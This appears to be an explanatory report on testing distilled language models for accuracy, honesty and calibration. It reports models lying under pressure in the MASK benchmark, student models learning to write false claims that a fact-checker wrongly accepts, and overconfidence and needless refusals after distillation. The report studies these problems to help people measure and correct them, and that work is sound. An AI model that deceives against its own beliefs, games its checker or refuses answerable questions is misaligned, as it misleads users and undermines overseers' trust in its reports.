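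After 20 rounds of varied examples, accuracy on 100 general questions also fell, from 81.0% to 62.3%. Most of the invented facts contradicted what the model already knew. The repeated sentences probably changed the weights more than the varied examples did, which could explain part of the difference in their effects. The exact percentages may not apply to ordinary updates, but they are a good reason to rerun the factual tests after every update.

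### Stating a fact and recognizing it

The form of the question matters too, because a model can often recognize a fact that it can't state. Davidson and colleagues taught eight models 150 invented facts from ten sentences each, then trained them on about 1,000 unrelated factual sentences. The models' ability to state the invented facts collapsed. Their ability to judge whether a proposed answer was right declined more slowly and leveled off at a higher score.

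In another experiment, the researchers replaced the answers in the training sentences with new ones. The models switched to stating the new answers, but when asked to judge answers, they accepted both the old and the new ones as correct. None of the new sentences said that the old answers were wrong, which is also true of many real updates. A developer who tests only with open questions would conclude that the update had worked.

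The gap also appears with real facts. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, and it was right half the time. When they proposed scores instead, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the altered ones. Suppose two people disagree about a score, one of them is right, and each asks the model about their own version. If the two judgments are independent, the model will support only the right person 70% of the time, accept both scores 10% of the time, and reject both 18% of the time.

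Smaller models distilled from larger ones had wider gaps. The table averages results for stock index prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers:

| Model | Stated the fact correctly | Judged a proposed answer correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, distilled | 62% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, distilled | 36% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, distilled | 30% | 63% |

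These models came from general distillation rather than from distilling truthfulness checks, and their smaller size may explain the difference. Guessing would score 50% on the judging questions and almost nothing on the open ones, so the two columns are not directly comparable. The smallest Gemini model accepted 78% of correct answers but rejected only 56% of false ones, which suggests it tended to agree with whatever answer the user proposed.

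A developer should test a distilled student on both answering open questions and judging proposed answers. Half of the proposed answers should be false, since a student that always agrees would otherwise score well. The false answers should be plausible, because rejecting "Banana" as the capital of France takes much less knowledge than rejecting "London". If the student improves only at judging, it may be useful for checking other answers, but its own answers will be no more accurate.

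### Why the final test needs a different checker

Training on a checker's verdicts teaches the student to write claims that the checker accepts, including false ones. Suppose a base model writes 300 claims, of which 200 are true, and the checker passes 90% of the true claims and 15% of the false ones. It passes 195 claims in total, for a measured precision of 65%. After training, the student writes the same number of true and false claims, and the checker still passes 90% of the true ones, but the student's new style leads it to pass 75% of the false ones. Measured precision rises to 85%, although actual precision is 67% both before and after training.

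Using the same checker also inflates the score for the base model with checking. If the procedure deletes every claim the checker rejects, the checker will give the remaining claims a perfect score. But 15 of the 195 remaining claims are false, so the actual precision is 92%.

| | Precision according to the training checker | Actual precision |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 65% | 67% |
| Base with checking | 100% | 92% |
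| Distilled | 85% | 67% |
| Retained gain | 57% | 0% |

Replacing the language model inside the checker helps only if that model caused the errors. Xilun Chen and colleagues changed the models but kept VeriScore's procedure, and they acknowledge that their student model may have learned VeriScore's quirks. A stronger test would also change the sources and the way the checker divides an answer into claims.

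People should check at least a sample of the answers. When people did this for FactTune, they found a smaller gain on medical questions than the automatic checker had. Min and colleagues paid $4 per biography, and at that price, checking 100 biographies from each of the three systems would cost $1,200.

Short questions with known answers avoid much of this problem. An invented name like Hoibalbali is very unlikely to appear by chance, so Davidson and colleagues could grade open answers by searching for the right name. Grading the same answers with a language model gave similar scores. Searching for a known answer doesn't work for biographies, which can contain many true claims that no answer key lists.

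### Why correct claims need their own count

Even with an accurate checker, the retained gain can be misleading if it is measured by precision alone. Suppose the base model's answer contains 20 true claims and 10 false ones, and checking reduces these to 18 and 2. A student that writes 9 true claims and 1 false one matches the checked answer's precision of 90%, so its retained gain is 100%, even though it makes half as many true claims as the checked answer.

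Two students can have nearly the same precision but differ in how many claims they make. Xilun Chen and colleagues trained two students with a reward for precision, detail and relevance, but gave detail ten times as much weight for one of them. Their precision was almost identical, at 67.1% and 67.0%. The student with the smaller weight on detail averaged 32.8 supported claims and 12.8 unsupported ones per answer, and the other averaged 44.2 and 17.0. A user who wants thorough answers might prefer the student with the larger weight, while one who has to act on every claim might prefer the other.

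Ideally, a developer would measure recall, which Li and colleagues define as the share of all relevant, correct facts that an answer covers. Nobody can list all of those facts for an open question, so any recall score relies on an estimate. VeriScore uses the median claim count, which Xilun Chen and colleagues considered too arbitrary, so they reported the number of supported claims instead.

Asking a judge model which answer is more informative doesn't replace counting claims. Wang and colleagues tried rewarding their student when a judge found its answer more informative than the original model's, but the number of claims barely rose. They suspect the judge, though told to ignore accuracy, kept choosing the student's shorter answers because the original model's contained so many errors. A judge can still catch true claims that don't answer the question, so the final test should both compare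 whole answers and count true and false claims.

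## Testing for honesty as well as accuracy

Counting true and false claims measures how accurate a student model is, but not whether its statements match what it treats as true. If a student calls Yo-Yo Ma a cellist in a biography and a flutist when asked directly, the biography is accurate, but the student can't have been honest both times.

### Statements, beliefs and facts

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, define three properties that are easy to confuse. For any statement *S*:

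- A truthful system states *S* only if *S* is true.
- An honest system states *S* only if it believes *S*.
- An undeluded system believes *S* only if *S* is true.

An honest and undeluded system must also be truthful, but a truthful system need not be both honest and undeluded, because it can state a truth that it doesn't believe. Evans and colleagues expect that a fully truthful system would almost certainly be honest too, but we can't assume the same of a student that gets 55% of questions right. They also point out that a system with no beliefs that says nothing is honest, undeluded and truthful, so a test must also measure how much a model answers.

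Philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs. For testing, it is enough to treat a belief as the answer a model gives consistently when someone asks neutrally in several ways. Under that definition, accuracy and honesty can come apart in either direction:

| Answers to neutral questions | Biography says | Accurate? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cellist every time | Cellist | Yes | Yes |
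| Flutist every time | Flutist | No | Yes |
| Flutist every time | Cellist | Yes | No |
| Cellist every time | Flutist | No | No |
| A different instrument each time | Cellist | Yes | Only if it expresses doubt |

The last row is a lucky guess. Everyday honesty also includes admitting ignorance, which Evans and colleagues treat as part of a wider standard they call broad truthfulness.

### The case that distillation buys only accuracy

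A fact-checker such as FActScore compares each claim with a source, not with what the student believes, so it gives "cellist" the same score in the first, third and last rows of the table. Preference training then makes the student more likely to say it in all three cases. The procedure doesn't require the student's other answers to change, such as its answer to whether Ma plays with a bow.

Experiments with invented facts show that this can happen. The models that Davidson and colleagues retrained stated the new answers but still accepted the old ones, and the student models that O'Neill and colleagues trained could often repeat a fact without being able to use it. Neither experiment used fact-checked answers, but both raised the probability of particular sentences, as training on verified answers does.

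Label errors make the problem worse. Suppose a student model consistently gives the right birth year for a violinist, but the checker approves a biography that gives the wrong year. Training on that biography teaches the student to write something that its other answers contradict.

Evans and colleagues nevertheless recommend judging AI systems mainly by whether their statements are true, because beliefs are hard to identify and a developer could build a system whose beliefs nobody can read. They also describe a loophole called strategic delusion. If training rewards a system both for honesty and for stating a certain falsehood, the system can do both by coming to believe the falsehood. A student could reach the same state by accident if it learned a checker's mistakes so thoroughly that all its answers agreed with them. It would then pass any honesty test while being wrong, so an honesty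 test can't replace an accuracy test.

### The reply from unseen subjects

The case against distillation is weaker when the benefits carry over to subjects not in the training data, as they did for FactTune's 59 unseen people. The student must have relied on something already in its weights that separates well-remembered facts from guesses. For example, it might have learned to state a birth year only when one year is much more probable than the others. A model that follows this rule mostly writes what it believes and leaves out the rest, which is a step toward honesty.

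Agreement among samples supports this reply more directly, because it scores each claim by how often the model's own answers repeat it. This is close to comparing the claim with the model's belief, as defined above. If a model consistently believes something false, training a student on agreement would make the student state the falsehood more often, so it would become more honest but less accurate.

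Researchers call the difference between what a model could state and what it does state the know–tell gap. Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, sort answers to factual questions into six types:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model knows the answer | Wanted | Know–tell gap | Know–tell gap |
| The model doesn't know | Lucky guess | Bad guess | Wanted |

An ordinary accuracy score counts the whole first column as success and everything else as failure, so it gives credit for lucky guesses but not for admitting ignorance.

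Dong and colleagues estimated what a model knew by sampling six answers to each training question. They counted the answer as known if at least one sample was right, and labeled the model honest on that question if all six had the same meaning. A model that gave the same wrong answer six times was therefore labeled honest but ignorant, though Evans and colleagues would call it deluded. During training, the prompt described the model's state of knowledge in words, and the reward depended on both that state and whether the answer was right.

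With Llama3-8B, 45.7% of responses were of the two wanted types on test questions from the same collections as the training data, compared with 34.0% on questions from a separate collection. These scores don't measure distillation alone, because a second model used Wikipedia passages to correct the final answers. As written, the part of the reward formula based on the state of knowledge is also the same for every answer to a given question, so declining earns no more than guessing wrong.

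Another possible explanation for FactTune's results is that the student may have learned that birth years are risky in general, without learning to tell which ones it knows. A developer can test this by looking at a single kind of fact. Suppose a model states a birth year in 90% of biographies before training, whether or not it knows the year. If it states 85% of the years it knows and 20% of those it doesn't after training, it has learned to use its own knowledge. If both figures fall to 50%, it has only changed its style. The refusals in Becker and colleagues' Recall Rewrite experiment suggest that the model learned to use its own knowledge, since nearly all were about people on whom the ordinary model hallucinated.

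### One hundred questions and three models

Suppose a developer trains two students from the same base model, then asks all three models 100 factual questions and lets them decline to answer. A model's guess rate is the number of questions it answers wrongly divided by the number it either answers wrongly or declines.

| | Right | Declined | Wrong | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 40 | 10 | 50 | 50/60 = 83% |
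| Model A | 55 | 0 | 45 | 45/45 = 100% |
| Model B | 42 | 40 | 18 | 18/58 = 31% |

Model A is the most accurate and also guesses the most, but it still gives 15 more right answers and 5 fewer wrong ones than the base model. Model B gives barely more right answers than the base model, but its answers are more reliable. When it answers, it is right 70% of the time, compared with 55% for A and 44% for the base model.

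The guess rate can also rise when a model improves. If B correctly answered 20 of the questions it had declined, it would have 62 right, 20 declined and 18 wrong. Its guess rate would rise from 31% to 47%, even though it made no new mistakes. A developer should therefore report the three counts along with the rate.

These counts alone can't prove that Model A is dishonest. It might consistently believe all 45 of its wrong answers, which would make it honest but mistaken. The developer can check by asking those 45 questions again in different words. If the answers change with the wording, Model A was guessing.

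### Why common tests reward Model A

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 paper by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, proves that declining to answer is never the best strategy on a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise. A student that guesses among 40 equally likely birth years earns 0.025 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for declining. The other, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its grading guide might still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

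They propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers. If the threshold is *t*, a right answer earns one point, declining earns zero, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, the average score for answering is:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 50% makes a wrong answer cost one point, and a threshold of 90% makes it cost nine. The choice of penalty changes which of the three models looks best:

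| | No penalty | Wrong answers cost 1 | Wrong answers cost 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 40 | −10 | −410 |
| Model A | 55 | 10 | −350 |
| Model B | 42 | 24 | −120 |

Model B overtakes A once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 0.48 points, roughly half of what a right answer earns. With a penalty of nine points, all three models score lower than one that declines every question. This scoring would be unfair if the prompt had not stated the penalty, which is why the researchers want the prompt to include the threshold.

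The same incentive affects training when developers reward only right answers. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) cites a study by Polina Kirichenko and colleagues in which training models to reason made them 24% worse, on average, at declining questions they should not answer, though that average comes from only two pairs of models. Mistakes in a benchmark's answer key add to the problem, because a model that repeats a wrong answer marked correct scores higher than one that declines. Ravikumar cites an estimate that 6.5% of questions in MMLU contain errors.

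### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that penalizes guessing. It has 6,000 short questions about subjects such as law, health and software. Models answer without search or other tools and are told that declining is better than giving a wrong answer. On a question about the heating value of a type of coal coke, "24.8" counts as right, "25" as partly right, "28.0" as wrong, and "I'm not certain" as declining.

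The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a wrong answer loses one point. Artificial Analysis also reports the guess rate, which it calls the hallucination rate, and counts partly right answers as not correct.

In the first results, GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but had a guess rate of 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, was only 16% accurate but had a guess rate of 26%. These figures imply that Haiku had a higher net score, about −6 compared with about −10 for GPT-5, despite giving fewer than half as many right answers. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, the score a model would get for declining every question.

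Models have improved greatly since then, but how much a model knows and how often it guesses still vary separately. In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranked Claude Fable 5.1 first for accuracy and Gemini 4 Carbon first for net score. Both sets of figures below are for high-effort settings, and those marked "about" were calculated from the published scores.

| | Right | Wrong | Guess rate | Net score |
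|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | 11% | 54 |

Claude Fable 5.1 resembles Model A, and Gemini 4 Carbon resembles Model B. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest guess rate, at 4%.

A developer can reduce guessing without giving up right answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that the guess rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. A low guess rate doesn't imply knowledge, though. The lowest rate Artificial Analysis listed that month was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

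Progress on this test may not extend to other factual tasks. According to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's guess rate was 38 points lower than its predecessor's. But in The Decoder's initial fact-checking test, it verified only about a quarter of the statements, fewer than its predecessor did.

Published hallucination rates also use different definitions. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra and later changed it to 2%. Neither figure is comparable with the 51% that Artificial Analysis measured. AA-Omniscience scores are also hard to compare over time. Artificial Analysis changed the grading model in August 2026 and in October removed questions that had become too easy, which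 lowered most models' net scores.

Scoring rules are starting to change. Raschka notes in *AA Intelligence Index* that the latest version of the firm's overall index gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to not guessing. This gives developers who want a high ranking some reason to teach a model to decline to answer rather than guess.

### Lying under pressure

AA-Omniscience shows how often a model answers when it doesn't know. It can't show whether a model will contradict something it does know. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests this by comparing a model's statements with its beliefs, using about 1,500 examples. Each example goes through three steps:

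1. The model receives a prompt that gives it a reason to state a falsehood. Applied to Yo-Yo Ma, such a prompt might ask for a press release from a flute maker that claims him as a lifelong flutist.
2. The researchers ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no facts, they also ask two indirect questions. If the answers are inconsistent, they record that the model has no belief.
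3. A judge model works out which version of the fact each response supports, and a program compares them. If the model's statement under pressure contradicts its belief, it counts as a lie.

Accuracy is a separate measure that compares the model's belief with the correct answer. In this example, a model that believes Ma is a flutist would be inaccurate, but not a liar. Evasive answers count as neither honest nor lies.

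The prompts cover six situations, summarized in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025). Some ask about well-known facts or about facts that the prompt supplies in private. Others ask the model to stand by an earlier falsehood, invent statistics, continue a misleading draft or write disinformation. Richard Ren and colleagues avoided prompts that presented new evidence, because a model might reasonably revise its beliefs in response. They also avoided placeholder names such as "John Doe", which could make a prompt look like a test.

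The tests covered 30 models available in early 2025. Among the ten with exact reported rates, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, in 26.6% of examples, and Grok 2 most often, in 63.0%. GPT-4o lied in 44.5%. The most capable models generally answered more than 70% of the neutral questions correctly, but no leading model was clearly honest under pressure in more than 46% of the examples.

Across 27 models, those trained with more computation were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). The scoring may explain part of the second correlation, because smaller models gave inconsistent answers more often, and the test can't count a model as lying if it has no recorded belief. Differences between companies' training methods may also matter. Even so, the results don't support the idea that a more accurate model is automatically more honest.

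The measurements contain some error. Human labels for 150 examples matched the automatic verdicts 86.4% of the time. The researchers also removed the pressure on GPT-4o and asked it whether its earlier statement had been true. Its replies matched the benchmark's verdict in 83.6% of the cases that counted as either honest or lies. Telling a model to be honest raised the honesty score somewhat, by 12.2 points for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 8.8 points for the 13-billion version.

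Nobody seems to have published MASK results for a model before and after distilling truthfulness checks into it. Ordinary biography prompts give a model no reason to lie, so training on them may barely improve its behavior under pressure. Training on prompts that contain pressure is more promising, since Yu and colleagues taught a model to resist misleading opinions in their System 2 Attention experiment. However, a user's mistaken opinion is a milder form of pressure than an instruction to deceive somebody.

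### A test plan for distilled students

A developer can run honesty tests on the three systems used to measure retained gain and on a student trained on unchecked answers. The tests should include some facts from the training data and some that never appeared in it. Three kinds of test cover most of what an accuracy score doesn't measure.

For each claim in a biography the student has written, the developer asks the student for the same fact in several neutral ways, then asks about something that follows from it. If the student writes that Yo-Yo Ma is a cellist, the developer could ask "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" and "Does Yo-Yo Ma use a bow when he performs?" The most useful measure is the share of true claims that the student's other answers contradict. If this share is much higher for facts from the training data than for other facts, the student has probably learned sentences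 that it doesn't believe.

The student must be allowed to say "I don't know" on these questions. Ravikumar describes a proof by Alexander Bastounis and colleagues that a system that always answers and reasons consistently across rewordings must be wrong infinitely often on some classes of problems, including in basic arithmetic. The theorem concerns idealized systems rather than current language models, but it is a reason not to reward consistency alone. A student that answers one wording and declines another is less reliable than it could be, but it hasn't contradicted itself.

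**Answers under pressure.** The developer first finds facts on which the student answers consistently, then asks about them in prompts that reward a different answer. The results should separate honest answers, evasions and lies, and report lies as a share of the facts that the student believes. Otherwise, distillation could seem to make a model less honest because it gives the model more beliefs to contradict. For example, a base model that believes 50 of 100 facts and lies about 20 of them lies about 40% of its beliefs. A student that believes 80 and lies about 28 tells more lies, but they make up a smaller share of its beliefs, 35%.

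Follow-up questions can catch misleading answers that contain no false claims. Evans and colleagues suggest asking a system whether a trusted third party would judge its earlier statement misleading. They call this truthfulness amplification, and it works only if the system answers the follow-up truthfully. A student that learned to omit awkward facts might well learn to answer the follow-up reassuringly too, so people should check a sample of the follow-up answers.

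Training on checked answers can inflate a student's confidence, so the developer should have the student state its confidence as a percentage with each answer, then compare those percentages with how often it is right. Suppose Model B gives 30 answers with 90% confidence and gets 27 right, and gives another 30 with 50% confidence and gets 15 right, for a total of 42. Its confidence matches its results exactly. If Model A claims 90% confidence in all 100 of its answers and gets 55 right, it is overconfident by 35 points.

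Besides comparing average confidence with overall accuracy, the developer should check that right answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. If Model A claimed 55% confidence in every answer, its confidence would match its overall accuracy but wouldn't help users tell right answers from wrong ones. The developer should also check that the student acts on its confidence, for example by asking the same questions with thresholds of 0%, 50% and 90% and the penalties from *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. An honest student should answer fewer questions as the threshold rises, and at 90%, at least about nine in ten of its answers should be right.

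## Correcting overconfidence and teaching the model to decline

Distillation can make a student fail these confidence tests, because the teacher's answers sound sure and the student learns their tone along with their content. The two main remedies are to train the student to state how likely it is to be right and to train it to decline when it is probably wrong.

### Certainty copied from a better-informed teacher

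In on-policy self-distillation, the student learns to match a copy of itself that is given extra evidence. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studies this training when every answer ends with a line such as "Confidence: 0.85". The training treats that number like any other text. A teacher given the correct solution predicts a number close to 1, so the student learns to write one too, even though it must answer without the solution.

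Let *X* be the question, *Z* the teacher's extra evidence and *A* the text of the answer. The student's chance of being right is *s*(*X*), and the teacher's is *t*(*X*, *Z*). Zhang and colleagues prove three propositions:

1. The student can't work out the teacher's confidence from the question. If *Z* carries any information about whether the answer will be right that *X* lacks, no function of *X* equals *t*(*X*, *Z*). The closest one, by squared error, is *s*(*X*), and its average squared error is E[Var(*t*(*X*, *Z*) | *X*)], which is greater than zero.
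2. The teacher's answers vary less. Entropy, *H* = −Σ *p* log *p*, is zero when a model always gives the same answer and grows as the model spreads its probability. The teacher's entropy is *H*(*A* | *X*, *Z*) = *H*(*A* | *X*) − *I*(*A*; *Z* | *X*), where *I* is the information that *Z* adds about the answer. A student that matches the teacher has to give up variation that reflected its own uncertainty.
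3. The teacher's confidence is too high for the student. Developers choose evidence that helps, so *t*(*X*, *Z*) − *s*(*X*) is positive on average.

In the earlier example where the next token names Yo-Yo Ma's instrument, the teacher's entropy is 0.38 and the student's is 1.03. Matching the teacher would remove most of the student's uncertainty, even if the student hadn't learned that Ma plays the cello.

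Suppose a teacher is right 90% of the time when it sees a useful worked solution and 30% of the time when it sees a useless one. The student sees neither and is right 60% of the time. If the developer picks solutions at random, the student's best estimate of the teacher's confidence is 60%, which is off by 30 points every time but matches the student's own accuracy. If the developer shows the teacher only useful solutions, the student learns to report 90% confidence and is overconfident by 30 points. Hiding the solutions from the student prevents it from copying the teacher's confidence accurately, but the student becomes overconfident because the developer selected only helpful ones.

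The first two proofs treat the student as an average of teachers given different evidence. A real student is a model given less evidence, so these results describe a tendency and can't predict the size of the effect.

### Confidence rose, but accuracy rose more

Zhang and colleagues used two kinds of self-distillation to train two models on chemistry questions and on tool use (choosing the right software command for a user's request). In SDFT, the method used to teach a model about natural disasters, the teacher receives a reference answer. In SDPO, it receives one of the student's successful attempts. The table gives the models' average stated confidence and, in brackets, how many percentage points this was above their accuracy.

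| Model and task | Original | After SDFT | After SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, chemistry | 89.7% (+58.7) | 97.2% (+48.1) | 93.5% (+12.9) |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 97.1% (+32.4) | 99.6% (+32.0) | 97.3% (+31.1) |
| Olmo-3-7B, chemistry | 83.1% (+49.3) | 88.2% (+43.0) | 94.9% (+31.9) |
| Olmo-3-7B, tool use | 91.1% (+36.7) | 98.1% (+30.5) | 98.5% (+30.5) |

Self-distillation raised confidence in all eight comparisons, though in one by only 0.2 points. The paper's figures show that accuracy rose more, so the gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed in all eight, although the paper says it widened. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on chemistry rose from 31.0% to 49.1% with SDFT and to 80.6% with SDPO. The distilled students were still badly overconfident.

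The gap widened when Zhang and colleagues tested SDFT students on the task they had not trained on. In three of the four tests it grew by only about half a point. In the fourth, where Olmo trained on tool use and answered chemistry questions, it grew from 49 to 57 points.

A better argument that distillation does harm is that it can make a model's confidence uninformative. The original Qwen3-8B gave a right tool-use answer strictly higher confidence than a wrong one in 39.6% of pairs. After SDFT, this fell to 8.5% because nearly every answer got the maximum confidence. It fell to zero when the researchers trained the model on chemistry and then on tool use. SDPO, however, raised the figure to 50.4%.

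The paper also describes a "Scaling Law of Miscalibration", meaning that more capable models remain overconfident. Its evidence is a test of 12 models from other developers on the same chemistry questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average stated confidence was 99.7%, while its accuracy was 71.9%. But Claude Opus 4.6, the most accurate of the 12, scored 83.8% on both measures, and GPT-5.2 was slightly underconfident. The companies have not published enough about their training to show whether distillation made the others overconfident.

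### Teaching the student its own success rate

The remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose keeps the teacher's help with the answer but replaces the teacher's confidence with a measurement of the student's ability:

1. The student answers a training question eight times without the extra evidence.
2. A program marks the answers. If six are right, the success rate is 0.75.
3. The student writes another answer, and the program replaces the confidence it stated with 0.75. The program makes the same change in the teacher's evidence, where the reference answer would otherwise end with a confidence of 1.
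4. The student learns to match the teacher on the edited text, as in ordinary self-distillation.

The program measures the rate again as training continues because the student improves. The confidence comes at the end of the text, so changing it barely affects what the student learns about the answer.

This distills a sampling check into a single pass. The eight attempts and the marking happen only during training, and the deployed student outputs its confidence as part of one answer. Eight attempts measure the success rate only roughly. If the true rate is 50%, the measured rate is typically off by about 18 points. With one attempt, the target is always 0 or 1, so the student learns to output one extreme or the other. Zhang and colleagues found that using more than eight attempts added little.

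In the table, calibration error is the average distance between confidence and accuracy, measured separately for groups of answers with similar stated confidence.

| SDFT, without and with measured success rates | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, chemistry | 49.1% → 50.0% | +48.1 → −11.8 | 0.486 → 0.266 |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 67.6% → 70.6% | +32.0 → −0.7 | 0.321 → 0.228 |
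| Olmo-3-7B, chemistry | 45.2% → 44.8% | +43.0 → +8.1 | 0.429 → 0.176 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tool use | 67.6% → 72.1% | +30.5 → +17.0 | 0.304 → 0.177 |

The paper highlights Qwen3-8B's average gap of −0.7 on tool use, but the model's confidence in individual answers was still well off, with a calibration error of 0.228. Overconfidence in some answers can cancel underconfidence in others. If a model is 90% confident in half its answers and 50% confident in the rest, but gets 70% of each half right, its average gap is zero and its calibration error is 0.2. On chemistry, Qwen3-8B became underconfident, with an average confidence of 38.2% and an accuracy of 50.0%.

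Accuracy did not fall, but the small gains on tool use are weak evidence of improvement. The scores are consistent with a test of only 68 questions, in which case Qwen3-8B's rise from 67.6% to 70.6% would amount to two more correct answers.

The student's confidence scores also became better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. On tool use, the share of pairs of right and wrong answers in which the right one got higher confidence rose from 8.5% to 55.5%. In one example, a user asked for the text of Proverbs 18:24 from an online Bible service. Both students wrongly added translation and language settings that the user had not asked for. The ordinary SDFT student gave its answer a confidence of 1.00, while the one trained on measured success rates gave its answer 0.10.

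An older remedy changes the reward in reinforcement learning by subtracting the squared difference between the model's stated confidence and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. One such method, RLCR, gave Qwen3-8B about the same calibration error on chemistry as measured success rates combined with SDPO (0.143 and 0.141). But accuracy with RLCR was 65.8%, compared with 80.3% for the measured rates with SDPO and 74.5% for GRPO without the penalty, so the penalty seems to have lowered accuracy by about nine points.

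Results on unfamiliar tasks don't clearly support Zhang and colleagues' argument that their student learns a general skill of judging itself. After training on tool use, the Qwen student's calibration error on chemistry was 0.358, much lower than the 0.599 of ordinary SDFT. But it was no better at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones (34.8% of pairs, against 35.3% for ordinary SDFT), so it may have just become less confident about everything. A student trained on chemistry had 95.4% confidence on tool use but was right 64.7% of the time.

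Smaller models can overcorrect. With measured success rates, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 was right about 58% of the time but claimed an accuracy of only about 30%. The paper treats this as an accurate sign of the model's limits, but a user who relied on it would discard many correct answers.

To mark the student's eight attempts at a question without an answer key, Zhang and colleagues compare them with one answer that the teacher writes while it can see the evidence. If the student gives the same wrong birth year eight times, a majority vote would put its confidence at 100%, but this comparison puts it at zero, provided that the teacher is right. On chemistry, calibration error was 0.271 with this comparison, nearly as low as the 0.266 from marking against an answer key.

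### Reasoning without expressions of doubt

Self-distillation can also suppress a student's expressions of doubt about its own reasoning. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) found this effect in models trained on mathematics problems. They warn that self-distilled models may be more likely to give wrong answers confidently.

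Removing those remarks may also make a model less accurate. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) prompted two Qwen models to solve problems without expressing doubt, then fine-tuned each model on 800 of its own solutions, all with correct final answers. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 13.3% to 6.7% and Qwen3-8B-Base's fell from 16.7% to 3.3%. The trained models also corrected their own mistakes less often.

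Those are drops from four problems to two and from five to one on a 30-problem test, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers compared the trained models with the originals, not with models trained on 800 ordinary solutions, so some of the drop may come from fine-tuning itself. Still, a developer who checked only the final answers would have accepted every training example.

### Rewards for declining

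Stated confidence leaves the user to decide which answers to trust. A developer can instead make that decision during training by rewarding the student for declining. The scoring rule in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* sets a confidence threshold through the penalty for wrong answers, and credit for declining can do the same. If a right answer earns *r* points, declining earns *d* and a wrong answer earns *w*, answering pays when the student's chance *p* of being right satisfies:

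*p* > (*d* − *w*)/(*r* − *w*)

| Right | Declined | Wrong | Confidence above which answering pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | −3 | 75% |

Giving half credit for declining therefore sets the same threshold as subtracting a point for each error.

With GRPO, the student learns the threshold by comparing its own attempts. Suppose it answers a question eight times and is right twice, wrong four times and declines twice. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and a refusal 0, the average score is −0.25. The right answers beat the average by 1.25 and the refusals by 0.25, so training makes both more likely. Training can't reinforce refusals if none of the eight attempts is one, so a developer may have to teach the student to say "I don't know" before using the reward.

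A strict threshold could also stop the student from improving. If the student has a 40% chance of recalling a fact and the threshold is 50%, it learns to decline. It then writes fewer answers to that question, so the reward has fewer chances to reinforce the right one. Having the student state its confidence instead avoids this and lets each user choose which answers to accept, such as those above 50% or 90%. But this is only useful if the stated confidence is accurate enough to separate right answers from wrong ones.

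Models also refuse for reasons other than ignorance, and published refusal rates often measure those refusals instead. In Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. These figures concern safety, and a model could score perfectly on both while still guessing at facts it doesn't know, such as birth years. But factual tests need a similar pair of figures, one for guesses and one for needless refusals.

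### Writing out a check before answering

Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, measured needless refusals by counting the questions that a model had answered correctly before training and declined afterward. Their method, VeriFY, teaches a model to test its own answer and to decline if the answer doesn't hold up. They build each training example in five steps:

1. The model answers a trivia question.
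2. A larger model writes a verification question, for example by rewording the original.
3. The model answers the verification question without seeing its first answer.
4. It answers the original question again, this time with the verification question and answer in its prompt.
5. The larger model judges whether the first and second answers agree. If they do, the example ends with the answer. If they don't, it ends with a refusal.

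The procedure resembles Chain-of-Verification, and the student still writes out every step of the check before its final reply. It therefore needs no outside help and only one generation, though a long one. In one training example, about 200 words of checking come before a ten-word refusal. Altinisik and colleagues do not report how many tokens the trained models use.

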